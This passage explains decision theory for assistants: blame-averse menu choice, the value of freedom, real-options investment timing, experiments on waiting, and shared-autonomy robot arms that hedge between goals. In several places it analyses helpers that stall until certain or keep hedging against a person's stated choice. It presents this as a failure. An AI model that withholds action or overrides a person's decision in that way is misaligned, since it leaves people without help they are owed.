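People who choose on someone else's behalf may also want fewer options because others will judge them afterwards. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, give the example of a doctor who must treat a patient after seeing the result of an imperfect test. The patient is one of two equally likely types. With two conventional treatments available, the doctor achieves an average benefit of 6. Adding an experimental treatment raises the average to 6.5, because it does very well for one type. But it also raises the average benefit achievable with perfect hindsight from 8 to 10, so the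 average shortfall for which someone might blame the doctor grows from 2 to 3.5. If each unit of shortfall reduces the doctor's payoff by $K$, the larger menu is worth $6.5 - 3.5K$ to the doctor and the smaller one $6 - 2K$, so the doctor prefers not to have the experimental treatment available when $K$ is above 1/3.

Cheung and Wang replace Kreps's first axiom with a weaker one, under which an extra option is sure to do no harm only if, however things turn out, some option already on the menu would have done at least as well. Such an option can still be useful as a safe choice, and nobody can later say that it would have been the best one. Fear of blame affects only which options the doctor wants to have, since they still choose the best treatment from the menu they have.

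In this model, extra options have a downside only because the doctor is uncertain about the patient's type. A doctor who knew the type would always choose the treatment that is best in hindsight, and an inferior option would add nothing, as in Kreps's model. Under uncertainty, a helper that expects blame may remove options that the person it serves would want. In Cheung and Wang's example, the patient loses 0.5 on average when the doctor leaves out the experimental treatment, although both want the patient to get well.

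### Whether freedom of choice has value in itself

All of these models value an option by what it does for the person's eventual choice or how they feel about it. Amartya Sen and others hold that freedom to choose also matters in its own right. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three conditions for measuring this freedom. First, all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, namely none. Second, two options offer more freedom than either alone. Third, adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one, does not change which menu offers more freedom.

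The only ranking that meets these conditions is by number of options. Suppose someone can travel by foot, bus, train or bike. Foot alone and bus alone offer equal freedom, so by the third condition they still do when the train is added to each. Repeating this step shows that all pairs are equal, then all sets of three, and so on, while each additional option increases freedom. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". It treats a red bus and an otherwise identical blue bus as two options, and it ranks a menu whose only meal is one the person loves no higher than a menu whose only meal is one they can't eat.

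Foster traces the result mainly to the first condition. He keeps it but relaxes the others, so a second option need not increase freedom, and removing a shared option from two sets may change their ranking. The remaining rankings depend on the number of options only up to some ceiling. If the ceiling is three, a helper has a reason to offer three dishes but not to add a fourth.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed valuing a menu by averaging the value of its best item over all the preferences a person might have. Foster notes that this can reduce to counting the menu's items when every possible preference is equally likely. Counting options, as empowerment does in its simplest form, is therefore a reasonable rule for an assistant that knows nothing about the person, but it becomes less suitable as the assistant learns what they want.

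Someone who thinks freedom is valuable in itself can accept all this and still object to committing, because learning the goal does not remove that value. Let $w$ be the value to the cook of having the second dish available for one more round. A helper that is certain of the goal should keep the second dish available only if $w$ is larger than what the cook loses by waiting that round. But if $w$ were larger in every round, the helper would do best never to serve breakfast. So anyone who wants to eat must, at least after a while, value the extra freedom less than what they lose by waiting.

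It seems right that the cook should decide how large $w$ is, because the cook gains the freedom and loses the time. In the economists' models, the person who will eat the meal also picks the menu. A cook who says "just make the parfait" has in effect picked a menu with one item, like the diner who goes to the vegetarian restaurant. By Pattanaik and Xu's measure, the cook now has less freedom, which is a reason for the assistant to make sure the cook had a real choice but a poor reason to overrule it.

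Sen's distinction between two aspects of freedom, the opportunities a person has and the process by which they choose, supports this. Foster illustrates it with versions of Jill's story in which society removes most occupations before she chooses, a village chieftain pressures her, or a government functionary picks her job. Even if she ends up in the job she would have chosen freely, many people would think something had gone wrong. An assistant that commits to a guess resembles the functionary, even when the guess is correct, so it has a reason to hedge or ask until the person chooses. If it keeps hedging after that for the sake of their freedom, it is also replacing their decision with its own.

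## When to give up an option: investment timing and the cost of waiting

Models of menus fix the moment when a person chooses, but a helper can keep both dishes possible for longer and longer, so it needs to know when to stop. Economists study this problem using *real options*. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an irreversible investment later. For example, a company that owns a plot of land can build on it now, in ten years or never, but once it has built, it can't get its money back.

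The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, compares the holder of a call option to a firm that can pay to build a factory. When the firm builds, it gives up the chance to wait for news, and Pindyck counts that loss as part of the cost of the investment.

### Building now or next year

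In Pindyck's example, a firm can build a widget factory for \$800. The factory will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for \$100 today. Next year the price will move to \$150 or \$50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

If the firm builds now, it can expect revenue worth \$1,100 in today's money, which leaves a profit of \$300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is \$386. The firm should therefore wait, although building now would be profitable.

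The difference of \$86 has two parts. If the firm waited a year and then built whatever the price was, it would lose the first \$100 of revenue and save about \$73 by paying for the factory later, a net loss of \$27. But the firm doesn't have to build. If the price falls, the factory will be worth only \$550, so not building avoids a loss of \$250. The price has a 50% chance of falling, so the right to refuse is worth \$114 in today's money.

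If the factory were cheaper, the firm would lose less from a fall in the price of its product. Pindyck calculates that the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than \$642.

This break-even figure does not depend on how far the price might rise. If the good price were \$1,500 instead of \$150, building now and waiting would both become more profitable by the same amount, because the firm ends up with a factory either way. List and Haigh (2010) describe this as the "bad news principle", under which only the bad outcome affects the timing. The principle only partly applies to a helper choosing between two meals. Starting the wrong meal also forfeits the right one, so a mistake matters more when the right meal is better.

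### The threshold for investing

The widget firm gets all its news on one day, but most prices move continuously. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982; journal version 1986) gives a rule for when to invest in that case. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* made that rule standard.

The firm can pay a fixed cost $I$ at any time for a project that is currently worth $V$. This value fluctuates at random, by percentages that are equally variable at every size. The rule needs three rates:

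- $r$ is the interest rate.
- $\sigma$ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the project's yearly percentage changes in value.
- $\delta$ is the payout, the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value. The firm forgoes this income while it waits.

The project's value grows on average at the rate $r - \delta$.

Arkin and Slastnikov (2015), in *Real Options and Threshold Strategies*, give a short derivation. Suppose the firm decides to invest the first time the project's value reaches some threshold $p$. It will then make a profit of $p - I$, but only at some unknown later date, and later money is worth less today. If the project is now worth $x$, the plan is worth

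$$(p - I)\left(\frac{x}{p}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The second factor is the average discount for the wait. The number $\beta$ in it is the positive solution of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta - 1) + (r - \delta)\beta - r = 0,$$

which is the power at which $V^\beta$ grows on average exactly as fast as interest accumulates. A higher threshold brings a larger profit but a longer wait. The plan is worth most when the derivative with respect to $p$ is zero, which gives $p = \beta(p - I)$, or

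$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}\, I.$$

Arkin and Slastnikov prove that no other way of timing the investment does better for a project of this kind. Dammann and Ferrari (2021), in *On an Irreversible Investment Problem with Two-Factor Uncertainty*, reach the same formula by smooth pasting, which requires the curves for the value of waiting and the value of investing now to meet at the threshold with the same slope.

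If the interest rate and the payout are both 4% and volatility is 20%, about that of the stock market when McDonald and Siegel wrote, the equation becomes $0.02\,\beta(\beta - 1) = 0.04$. Then $\beta = 2$, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. The table compares this threshold with others for a project that costs 100 and is now worth 100.

| Invest when the value reaches | Profit at that time | Average discount | Worth today |
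|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.44 | 22.2 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 25.0 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.11 | 22.2 |
| 400 | 300 | 0.06 | 18.8 |

If the project were already worth 150, investing at once would bring a profit of 50. Waiting until it was worth 200 would have a value of 56.25, so the firm should still wait.

Under the best policy, the firm often never invests. When the interest and payout rates are equal, the project's value is not expected to grow, and a project now worth 100 has only an even chance of ever reaching 200. The firm accepts the risk of never investing because it can do without the project.

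### When volatility or the payout falls

If the volatility in this example falls to 10%, the threshold falls from 2 to 1.42 times the cost. At 5% it is 1.19 times, and as volatility approaches zero, the threshold approaches the cost itself. With no volatility, the firm has no surprises to wait for and loses income every year it delays.

This limit depends on the interest and payout rates being equal. If the payout rate is lower than the interest rate, the project grows on average, and the threshold falls only to $r/\delta$ times the cost. With a payout of 2% and interest at 4%, a firm facing no uncertainty should still wait until the project is worth twice its cost. The firm already knows what will happen, so it isn't waiting for information.

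The payout has a much larger effect. The next table keeps the interest rate at 4% and the volatility at 20%.

| Payout forgone by waiting | $\beta$ | Threshold, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.56 | 1.39 |
| 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2% | 1.41 | 3.41 |
| 1% | 1.19 | 6.37 |
| 0.1% | 1.02 | 60.3 |
| 0 | 1.00 | none |

As the payout falls towards zero, the threshold grows without limit. McDonald and Siegel point out that the firm never invests when the payout is zero. It loses no income by waiting and saves interest by paying later, so it always gains by delaying, however valuable the project has become.

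An assistant that ignores what the person loses by waiting has the same problem. In the two-meal example, it won't start a meal until it is certain which one the cook wants. If the cook's signals are right 80% of the time, the assistant's belief approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the assistant never starts. More accurate signals would bring the belief close to 1 sooner, but the assistant would still wait as long as they could be wrong. An assistant that maximises the number of open options also ignores what the person loses by waiting.

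A positive payout is enough to produce a stopping point even when the uncertainty is permanent. In this model, the project's value is as unpredictable after fifty years as on the first day, but the firm should still invest once the value reaches the threshold.

The firm should also invest at a lower project value if it might lose the opportunity, for example because a competitor may bring out a better product. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant risk of such a loss has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In the example with a threshold of twice the cost, a risk of 8% a year lowers the threshold to 1.5 times the cost, and a risk of 20% lowers it to 1.33 times. If the opportunity ends on a known date, the threshold falls to the cost by that date. A helper should likewise commit on weaker evidence if the cook may give up on breakfast or has to leave for work at eight.

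### Waiting in order to learn

Environmental economists had studied irreversible decisions before McDonald and Siegel. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, argued that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be slower to do something irreversible. McDonald and Siegel give the example of a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. If the government waits, it can still build the canal later, but once it builds the canal, it can't repair the damage to the park. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs, including the loss of the park, by a certain amount.

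Arrow and Fisher call the extra value of waiting *quasi-option value*. It is the difference between what delay is worth to someone who will use the information that arrives in the meantime and what it is worth to someone who will ignore it. In the widget example, it is the \$114 the firm gains from the right to refuse. The other \$27 is the loss from delay, which the firm bears whether or not it learns anything.

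Like the value of information in general, quasi-option value is zero when new information could not change the decision. Even when it is positive, it may be too small to justify the delay. A canal with large enough benefits would still be worth building at once, as would a widget factory that cost \$600.

The firm in McDonald and Siegel's model always knows what the project is worth today and waits because the value may change, but a helper doesn't know what a bowl of oatmeal is worth to the cook even now. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (Gierens and Neumann, 2025) studies a case closer to the helper's. The project's profits grow at one of two average rates, and the firm doesn't know which. It watches the profits, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and decides when to invest.

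They prove that the firm should invest when current profits exceed a threshold, and that the threshold falls as the firm becomes more confident of the higher growth rate. Suppose the project costs 100, the interest rate is 5%, the volatility is 20%, and profits grow at either 0% or 3% a year. A firm certain of 3% growth should invest once profits reach 7.7 a year, while a firm certain of no growth should wait until they reach 9.3. An unsure firm's threshold lies between the two.

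If profits are already 9.5 a year, learning the growth rate is worth nothing, because the firm should invest at once whichever growth rate is true. If profits are 8.5, it matters, because the firm should invest at one growth rate and wait at the other. But in Gierens and Neumann's numerical examples, even when learning the growth rate immediately was useful, it was generally worth less than a tenth of the cost of the investment.

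They also found that the firm should wait longer when it learns faster, because it then learns more from each month of waiting. Likewise, a helper watching a cook should wait longer when the cook's movements are about to reveal the dish. Being told the answer straight away is also worth less to a fast learner, who would soon have found out anyway.

In their model, the reason to wait also fades as the firm learns. The firm's belief fluctuates in proportion to $\pi(1 - \pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability of the higher growth rate, so a belief of 0.99 moves only about a twenty-fifth as much as a belief of 0.5. A helper's uncertainty about a fixed goal shrinks in the same way, whereas the value of McDonald and Siegel's project stays equally volatile forever. A nearly certain helper is therefore like a firm whose project has almost no volatility.

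### Whether people wait for the right length of time

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, tested the investment rule in a laboratory. Participants watched the value of an investment fluctuate and chose when to pay a fixed cost $C$ for it. The opportunity could expire at random before they invested. The best policy was to invest when the value first reached $(1 + w^*)C$, where $w^*$ is the premium for waiting. A premium of 1 means investing at twice the cost. The best premium was low, medium or high, depending on the treatment.

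An earlier version, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, reports an experiment with 69 participants, each playing 80 periods. When the best premium was low, participants on average invested at close to the right value. When it was medium or high, they invested too early, though they waited for higher values when the best premium was higher. By the last 20 periods, they were close to the best policy.

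Participants responded too weakly to changes in volatility and in the risk of expiry. They reacted consistently after losing money by investing early, while their reactions to missing an opportunity varied more from person to person but were stronger on average. In simulations by Oprea and colleagues, learning from mistakes in this way led to nearly the best policy.

The experiment in *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2019) is closer to a helper's problem, because participants had to find out which of two possibilities was true. A computer chose one of two urns at random. One held six white balls and four black, and the other held four white and six black. Participants could pay to see balls drawn from the chosen urn, one every two seconds, before guessing which urn it was. A correct guess earned 20 Australian dollars and a wrong one nothing. Each of the 162 students played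 80 rounds, seeing the result after each.

Each ball cost \$0.10, \$0.50 or \$1, depending on the group. The best policy is to stop as soon as one colour leads by a certain number of balls.

| Price of a ball | Lead at which to stop | Probability of a correct guess at that point |
|---|---|---|
| \$0.10 | 5 | 88% |
| \$0.50 | 2 | 69% |
| \$1 | 1 | 60% |

At the highest price, the participant should look at a single ball and guess, with a 40% chance of being wrong.

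Participants bought too many balls when they were expensive and too few when they were cheap. These mistakes cost them 10% to 25% of what they could have earned. With practice, they came closer to the best policy when information was relatively expensive, and ended up quite near it at the highest price. The published version, *Learning to hesitate* (2021), shows that random errors in judgement could produce this pattern without a general preference for waiting or haste.

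List and Haigh found that the behaviour of both students and professional traders broadly matched the options model's predictions. Together, these experiments suggest that people understand roughly when waiting is worth more but adjust too little. In both experiments described in detail, people stopped too early when they should have waited longest. Descamps and colleagues also found that people waited too long when waiting was expensive.

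The participants improved with a lot of feedback. They lost their own money when they mistimed a decision, and they could try again dozens of times. An assistant that makes a person wait may never find out what that person lost by waiting. If people also stop the assistant sooner after a wrong start than after a slow one, it will receive more evidence against committing than against waiting.

### What carries over to assistance

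A firm that delays loses its own revenue and can usually find the amount in its accounts, but an assistant has to estimate the loss because it falls on the person being helped. The loss also varies between people and between days. A cook who is catching a train loses more from a minute's delay than the same cook does on a Sunday, even if the robot is equally unsure of the dish on both days.

In the two-meal example, underestimating the loss from delay did more harm than overestimating it. The difference can be larger when an investment is already profitable. For the project that costs 100 and is now worth 150, with a payout of 4%, the best policy is worth 56.25. An investor who greatly overestimates the payout invests at once and makes 50, while one who assumes it is zero never invests and makes nothing.

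Firms and helpers also get their information from different sources. Widget prices move whether or not the firm builds a factory, and Gierens and Neumann's firm can watch the profits before it invests. A helper learns mainly from what the person does, so a robot may learn nothing while the cook waits to see which dish it makes. The widget firm would be in the same position if it couldn't learn next year's price until it had built the factory, and waiting would then cost it \$27.

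Many of a helper's commitments are also easier to undo than a factory or a canal. McDonald and Siegel note that waiting would have no value if an investor could always recover the cost. Most cases fall between full recovery and none, like the office equipment Pindyck mentions, which a firm can resell only for much less than it paid.

Suppose the firm in the widget example could sell the \$800 factory next year, once it knew the price of widgets. If the price had fallen, keeping the factory would still be worth \$550 to the firm, so a resale offer below that would make no difference. At a resale price of \$740, building now and waiting would be equally good. With a full refund of \$800, building now would be better by \$27, which is the loss from delay. The firm should therefore wait unless it can recover more than nine-tenths of its money, so a partly reversible commitment may still be worth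 delaying.

How much of a mistake a helper can undo depends on what it has done and how soon it notices. A robot that has put a pan of water on the stove can take it off again, but it can't get dry oats back once it has poured them in. It can therefore start heating the water while it is still unsure whether the cook wants oatmeal, and wait until it is more confident to add the oats. This shortens the delay if the cook wants oatmeal and wastes little if they don't. If an assistant won't start a task until it is confident enough for the least reversible step, the person also has to wait for steps it could have safely done earlier, such as heating the water.

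The investment rule also assumes that doing nothing is acceptable. A firm that never builds keeps its money, so it can accept a policy that leaves it without a project half the time. A cook whose helper never starts goes hungry or has to make breakfast alone. If either dish would be better for the cook than no breakfast, the helper can't protect them from a bad outcome by declining to act. The high thresholds in the investment examples are therefore a poor guide to how certain a helper must be. The helper has to compare starting now with the breakfast it could realistically still provide after waiting.

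## Robots that help with several possible goals at once

A robot arm moves a little at a time, and its first movements may bring it closer to several things a person might want. It can therefore hedge while moving, whereas a firm either builds its factory or waits. Roboticists have studied this kind of hedging in *shared autonomy*, where a person and an automated system control one device or task together.

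Typically, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, which is tedious because the input is noisy and a joystick controls fewer directions of movement than the arm has. The arm could do most of the work itself if the system could predict which object the person wanted, and many systems wait to help until they can. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) presents a method that starts helping straight away with all the objects the person might want.

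### From joystick input to help

Suppose a cup and a bowl are on a table, both 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand. The cup is 30 cm to the left and the bowl 30 cm to the right, so each is 50 cm away in a straight line. The robot starts by assigning a probability of 1/2 to each being the person's goal.

It first updates its belief from the joystick. It assumes that the person steers fairly efficiently, so an input that would be a detour on the way to an object is evidence against that object. In the simplified form that Javdani and colleagues used in their experiment, the new belief is

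$$b'(g) \propto b(g)\,e^{-\Delta_g(u)},$$

where $\Delta_g(u)$ is how much the input $u$ adds to the cost of reaching the goal $g$, compared with the best input.

Suppose each centimetre of detour counts as 0.1. If the person steers the hand 10 cm straight towards the cup, it is still 48.2 cm from the bowl, so someone who wanted the bowl would have made a detour of 8.2 cm. The robot's belief that the person wants the cup rises to 0.69, and to 0.86 after another 10 cm. Steering straight ahead would be a detour of 2.4 cm for either object, so the belief would stay at 1/2.

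The robot ignores its own movements when it updates its estimate of the person's goal. If it counted them, it would treat its help in moving towards the cup as evidence that the person wanted the cup, and it would grow more and more confident in its guess.

The robot then considers a possible movement $a$ and calculates the *cost-to-go* for each goal, which is the expected remaining cost of reaching that goal from the present state. Javdani and colleagues had the robot assume that the person would stop steering and let it finish alone. This is easy to compute, and it works even if the robot's model of the person is wrong. An object can often be grasped in many ways (the paper shows a ball with 16), and the robot uses the one with the lowest cost, because the person doesn't mind which it is. It can't choose between the cup and the bowl this way, because that choice matters to the person.

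Finally, the robot weights each cost by its belief and adds them up:

$$Q(b, a, u) = \sum_{g} b(g)\, Q_g(x, a, u).$$

Here $x$ is the arm's current state and $Q_g$ is the cost of making the movement $a$ and then doing whatever is best for the goal $g$. The robot chooses the movement with the lowest total. The cost includes a penalty for departing from the person's command, so the robot adds its help to the person's steering instead of replacing it.

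Ignoring that penalty, moving the hand 10 cm straight ahead would leave it 42.4 cm from both objects. Moving it 10 cm straight towards the cup would leave it 40 cm from the cup and 48.2 cm from the bowl. If each is equally likely to be the goal, that averages 44.1 cm, so going straight ahead is better. If the belief in the cup is 0.9, going towards the cup is better because the expected distance is then 40.8 cm.

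### Why the robot never tries to find out

The weighted sum is a shortcut. The full problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a series of decisions in which part of the situation, here only the person's goal, is hidden. A full solution would account for what the robot might learn after every movement and how it would use that, which is far too much to compute. Fern and Tadepalli showed that finding the best action is PSPACE-complete even for an assistant that only suggests actions for a person to accept or reject, which means no efficient solution is known.

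The shortcut treats the goal as unknown for one more movement and known from then on, because each $Q_g$ is calculated as if the robot will do the best thing for $g$ afterwards. Roboticists call this *hindsight optimisation* or the QMDP approximation. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that it never underestimates the value of a situation. In the two-meal example with signals that are right 80% of the time, waiting for one signal when both meals are equally likely is worth 7.4, but the approximation gives 9, as if the signal were certain to be right.

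If a robot expects to know the goal at the next step whatever it does, it has no reason to act to learn the goal. It would calculate that asking the person a question takes time and gains nothing. Its uncertainty may still fall, but *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls any such reduction "merely incidental".

The same optimism can make a helper wait too long for information it isn't looking for. In the two-meal example with a delay penalty of 1, the helper should act on the first 80% signal. A helper using this approximation would wait until its belief reached 0.875, because it would expect to get the full answer in the next round.

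Javdani and colleagues argue that the approximation suits a joystick, because a person who is steering gives the robot information all the time. They also think it would frustrate people if the robot kept questioning them, or moved against their steering to see how they reacted. The error also does less damage here than in cooking, because the robot can reverse a small movement of the arm. The method would be a worse choice for a robot about to pour milk over the oats, because it couldn't reverse that.

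### Two positions of the hand

How much the robot can help before it knows the goal depends on where its hand is. In the example, the straight lines from the starting position to the cup and the bowl both lead forwards, and differ only in whether they go left or right. The robot weights each direction by the probability that it leads to the person's goal. The forward parts add up and the sideways parts partly cancel, so the forward help is equally strong whatever the probabilities are, while the sideways help is proportional to the difference between them.

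When the hand is level with the objects and halfway between them, with the cup 30 cm to the left and the bowl 30 cm to the right, each centimetre towards one object is a centimetre away from the other. If both objects are equally likely to be the goal, the robot gives no help and only follows the joystick. As the probability it assigns to one object rises, its help towards that object increases linearly.

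The table shows the strength of the robot's help toward the cup, as a share of the help it would give if it were certain. The last column is for a robot that predicts a single goal and helps only once its belief in that goal passes 0.8.

| Belief in the cup | Hedging, both objects ahead | Hedging, halfway between them | Predicting one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0 |
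| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hedging robot has no rule for when to commit. Its help shifts towards the cup as its belief in the cup grows, and at certainty it behaves exactly like a robot that was told the goal at the start. It minimises the expected cost of reaching the person's goal, so the bowl has no effect once its probability is zero. A little remaining doubt makes little difference. When the robot's belief in the cup is 0.9, it gives up 7% of its help from the first position and 20% from the second.

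If the person lets go of the joystick when both objects are equally likely to be the goal, the hand moves forward until it is level with the objects and stops halfway between them. Like the kitchen robot that has cut all the fruit, it can then make no more progress that serves both goals. If the person wanted the cup, the hand still has 30 cm to go and will have travelled 70 cm in all instead of 50.

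At a belief of 0.6, the hand would slowly drift all the way to the cup, because the cup would pull a little harder than the bowl. This drift depends on how cost is measured. Kris Hauser's earlier system, which also helped with all the candidate goals at once, used squared distance. The expected cost is then lowest at the average of the objects' positions, weighted by belief. Even at a belief of 0.9, a robot would aim 6 cm to one side of the cup, and it would reach the cup only once it was certain. The cost that Javdani and colleagues chose behaves like plain distance until the hand is close to a target, where the pull weakens.

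### Predicting one goal first

The usual alternative is to *predict, then act*: the robot picks the most probable goal and helps with that one alone. In some systems, the robot takes over once it is confident enough. In others, it shares control throughout, as in the policy blending that Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, set out. If $U$ is the movement the person commands and $P$ is the movement the robot would make towards its predicted goal, the arm carries out

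$$(1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and should be larger when the prediction is better. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) calls this kind of formula a de facto standard among shared control researchers.

Blending and hedging behave similarly when the hand is halfway between two objects, because the hedging robot's help there also grows with its confidence. They differ when both objects are ahead. If the two are equally likely, a blending robot with a sensible $\alpha$ gives little or no help, although it could safely move forward.

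Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, report an experiment on how strongly a blending robot should help. Eight people moved their arms to steer a robot called HERB towards the farther of two objects. In half the tasks, the researchers gave the robot the right goal. In the other half, it predicted the nearer object and kept that prediction until the person had steered closer to the right one. Each person did every task with a timid robot, which never took full control, and with an aggressive one, which took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

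Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong prediction added about 30 seconds. People finished sooner with the timid robot when the prediction was wrong, but all eight finished sooner with the aggressive one when the prediction was right and the object was hard to reach. Across all the tasks, the aggressive robot would save time only if fewer than 16% of its predictions were wrong.

This is a measured version of the threshold in the two-meal example. A break-even point of 16% means that a wrong takeover lost about five times as much time as a right one saved, so a robot should be about 84% sure before it takes over. The exact figure is unreliable because the study had only eight people and the researchers staged the mistakes, but it suggests that a robot shouldn't take over on a best guess alone. A robot that hedges can start helping below such a threshold by limiting itself to movements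 that are useful for every likely goal.

People also cared about more than time. When the task was easy and the prediction right, half of them preferred the timid robot even though it was slightly slower, and some said they felt more in control with it.

Dragan and colleagues also tried to make prediction easier by training people to exaggerate their movements, for example by swinging wide to the left when they wanted the object on the left. They scored the robot's predictions from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right). Training four people to control HERB raised the average score only from 0.19 to 0.27. Training another four to control a simulated robot with the proportions of a human arm raised it from 0.21 to 0.42. People can therefore supply some of the information that a hedging robot doesn't look for, if the controls let them.

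Newer methods still give more help when the robot is more confident about the goal. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) derives that the best $\alpha$ falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. The robot in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* starts to help when its belief reaches 0.8, and then only with an $\alpha$ of 0.1.

### Picking up objects

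Javdani and colleagues compared their method with blending by testing both on ten people with experience in robotics. A canteen, a block and a cup stood on a table in front of a robot arm. Each person used two joysticks, one for horizontal movement and one for height, and picked up every object once with each system. Half of the participants used the blending system first. Nobody told the participants how either system worked.

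With hedged help, people picked up the objects significantly faster and used the joysticks significantly less. The advantage was larger in trials where blending took a long time.

But people did not like hedged help more. They felt more in control with blending, and when asked on a scale of 1 to 7 whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.9 and hedged help 4.1. On a direct comparison, where 1 meant blending, 7 meant hedged help and 4 was neutral, the average was 2.9. With so few people, neither difference was statistically significant. Still, Javdani and colleagues had expected people to prefer the faster system, as they had in several earlier studies, and people noticed that hedged help was faster. One participant said that they had learned to work a little faster with it but still disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own.

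To check whether hedging was what some people disliked, Javdani and colleagues worked out what the robot would have done in the same trials if it had known the goal. One person who preferred blending had sometimes steered against the robot, and would have had to do so even if it had known the goal. This person apparently disagreed with the robot about how to reach the object, not about which object to reach. Another person, who preferred hedged help, let the arm do most of the moving and only corrected it. All three objects lay in the same direction along one axis, and this person never steered along that axis.

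The experiment also gave the hedging robot an advantage. The blending system measured its confidence by the hand's distance from the nearest target, so it gave no help at the starting position, whereas the hedging robot helped from the first moment. Some of the time saved may have come from this difference. A blending system that judged its confidence from the person's steering might have started helping sooner, but with three objects ahead of the hand, it would still have had to wait for the person to steer towards one of them.

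### Feeding and gift-wrapping

The same researchers, with more collaborators, later tested the method on a task where prediction is harder. They had 23 people steer a fork on a robot arm towards bites of food. For 69% of the time, the predictor was not confident about which bite the person wanted, and a blending robot can't help much without a confident prediction.

Suppose two bites are 4 cm apart on a plate and the fork starts 30 cm above the point midway between them. If the person steers straight towards one bite for 20 cm, this is a detour of only half a centimetre for someone who wants the other. With detours counted as in the cup example, the robot's belief that the person wants the nearer bite rises from 0.5 to only about 0.51 over those 20 cm. A robot that waits for a belief of 0.8 would give no help on that stretch. But the directions to the two bites are nearly the same, so at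 the start, hedged help at even odds is more than 99% as strong as help from a robot that knows the goal.

In this study, hedged help was faster and more successful than blending, and people ranked it higher, although a feeding robot that hedges can get in the way by pulling the fork back. The grasping study had a different result. One possible explanation is that people accept a more active robot when the alternative leaves them to do most of the steering, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

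The researchers also applied the method to gift-wrapping, where a person and a robot did separate work on a shared set of boxes. They could not use the same box at once, so the robot had to avoid the person's next box instead of helping them reach it. Suppose the robot estimates a 45% chance that the person will want the first box next, 40% for the second and 15% for the third. A robot that considers only the most likely box avoids the first but treats the other two as equally safe, so it may pick the second and have a 40% chance of getting in the way. A robot that uses all three probabilities picks the third, which reduces that chance to 15%.

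People spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often when it hedged than when it predicted a single goal. The results for completion time were mixed. Keeping out of someone's way doesn't necessarily finish the job sooner, because a robot that always takes the box the person is least likely to want may have to reach farther or leave an awkward box until last.

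## When help spread over several goals gets in the person's way

A hedging robot can be slow for a good reason, because it may be about to learn what the person wants. It obstructs the person when its action differs from the best action for the goal it considers most likely, and that difference costs the person more than further information is worth. Write $a_h$ for the hedged action, $a_{\hat g}$ for the best action for the leading goal, and $c$ for the delay and effort that another round of hedging adds. The robot obstructs the person when

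$$a_h \neq a_{\hat g} \quad\text{and}\quad c > \text{value of information}.$$

In the two-meal example, suppose that a round of delay loses 1 and the helper's belief in the likelier meal is 0.7. Waiting a round for the full answer isn't obstruction, because the answer is worth 2.4, but waiting for one signal that is right 80% of the time is, because that signal is worth only 0.8. A robot that cuts fruit for both dishes can't obstruct the cook in this sense, since cutting fruit is also the best action for the likelier dish.

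Comparing a robot's action with the one it would take if it were certain of the leading goal helps diagnose why it annoys someone. If the two actions are the same, hedging isn't the cause. The robot may have the wrong goal, or a bad way of reaching the right one.

### A hand that stops between two objects

Suppose the robot hand is halfway between a cup and a bowl, each 30 cm away, and moves 10 cm a second. The person's steering will reveal the goal after one second. If the hand waits until then, it reaches the right object after four seconds. If it moves towards the cup instead, it takes three seconds when the person wants the cup and five when they want the bowl.

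Waiting loses one second and a wrong start loses two, so the threshold for committing is $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. A robot that stands still therefore obstructs the person as soon as one object is slightly more likely to be the goal than the other. The threshold is this low because the hand can easily turn back.

When two objects are equally likely to be the goal, waiting does no harm on average, as long as more information is coming. But if the person has let go of the joystick to see what the robot will do, waiting wastes time. The robot should then move a little towards either object, and the person will probably react if it is the wrong one. Hindsight optimisation does not account for this because it assumes that the goal will be known at the next step whatever the robot does.

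Some robots stall even when one goal is much more likely than the others. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) analyses a simplified robot in open space, where the pull toward each goal grows with distance. As in Hauser's system, the hand settles at the average of the goals' positions, weighted by the robot's belief in each. When its belief in the cup is 0.9, the hand stops 6 cm short of it. With each moment of waiting there, the person loses five times as much as they could gain, even if waiting revealed the goal for certain.

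In this model, the joystick only changes the robot's belief, which shifts where the robot's hand settles. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control. The person also can't move the hand outside the region between the goals, for example to get it out of the way. Robots that add the person's own steering to their help, such as Javdani and colleagues', are less restrictive.

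### A fork that kept going back

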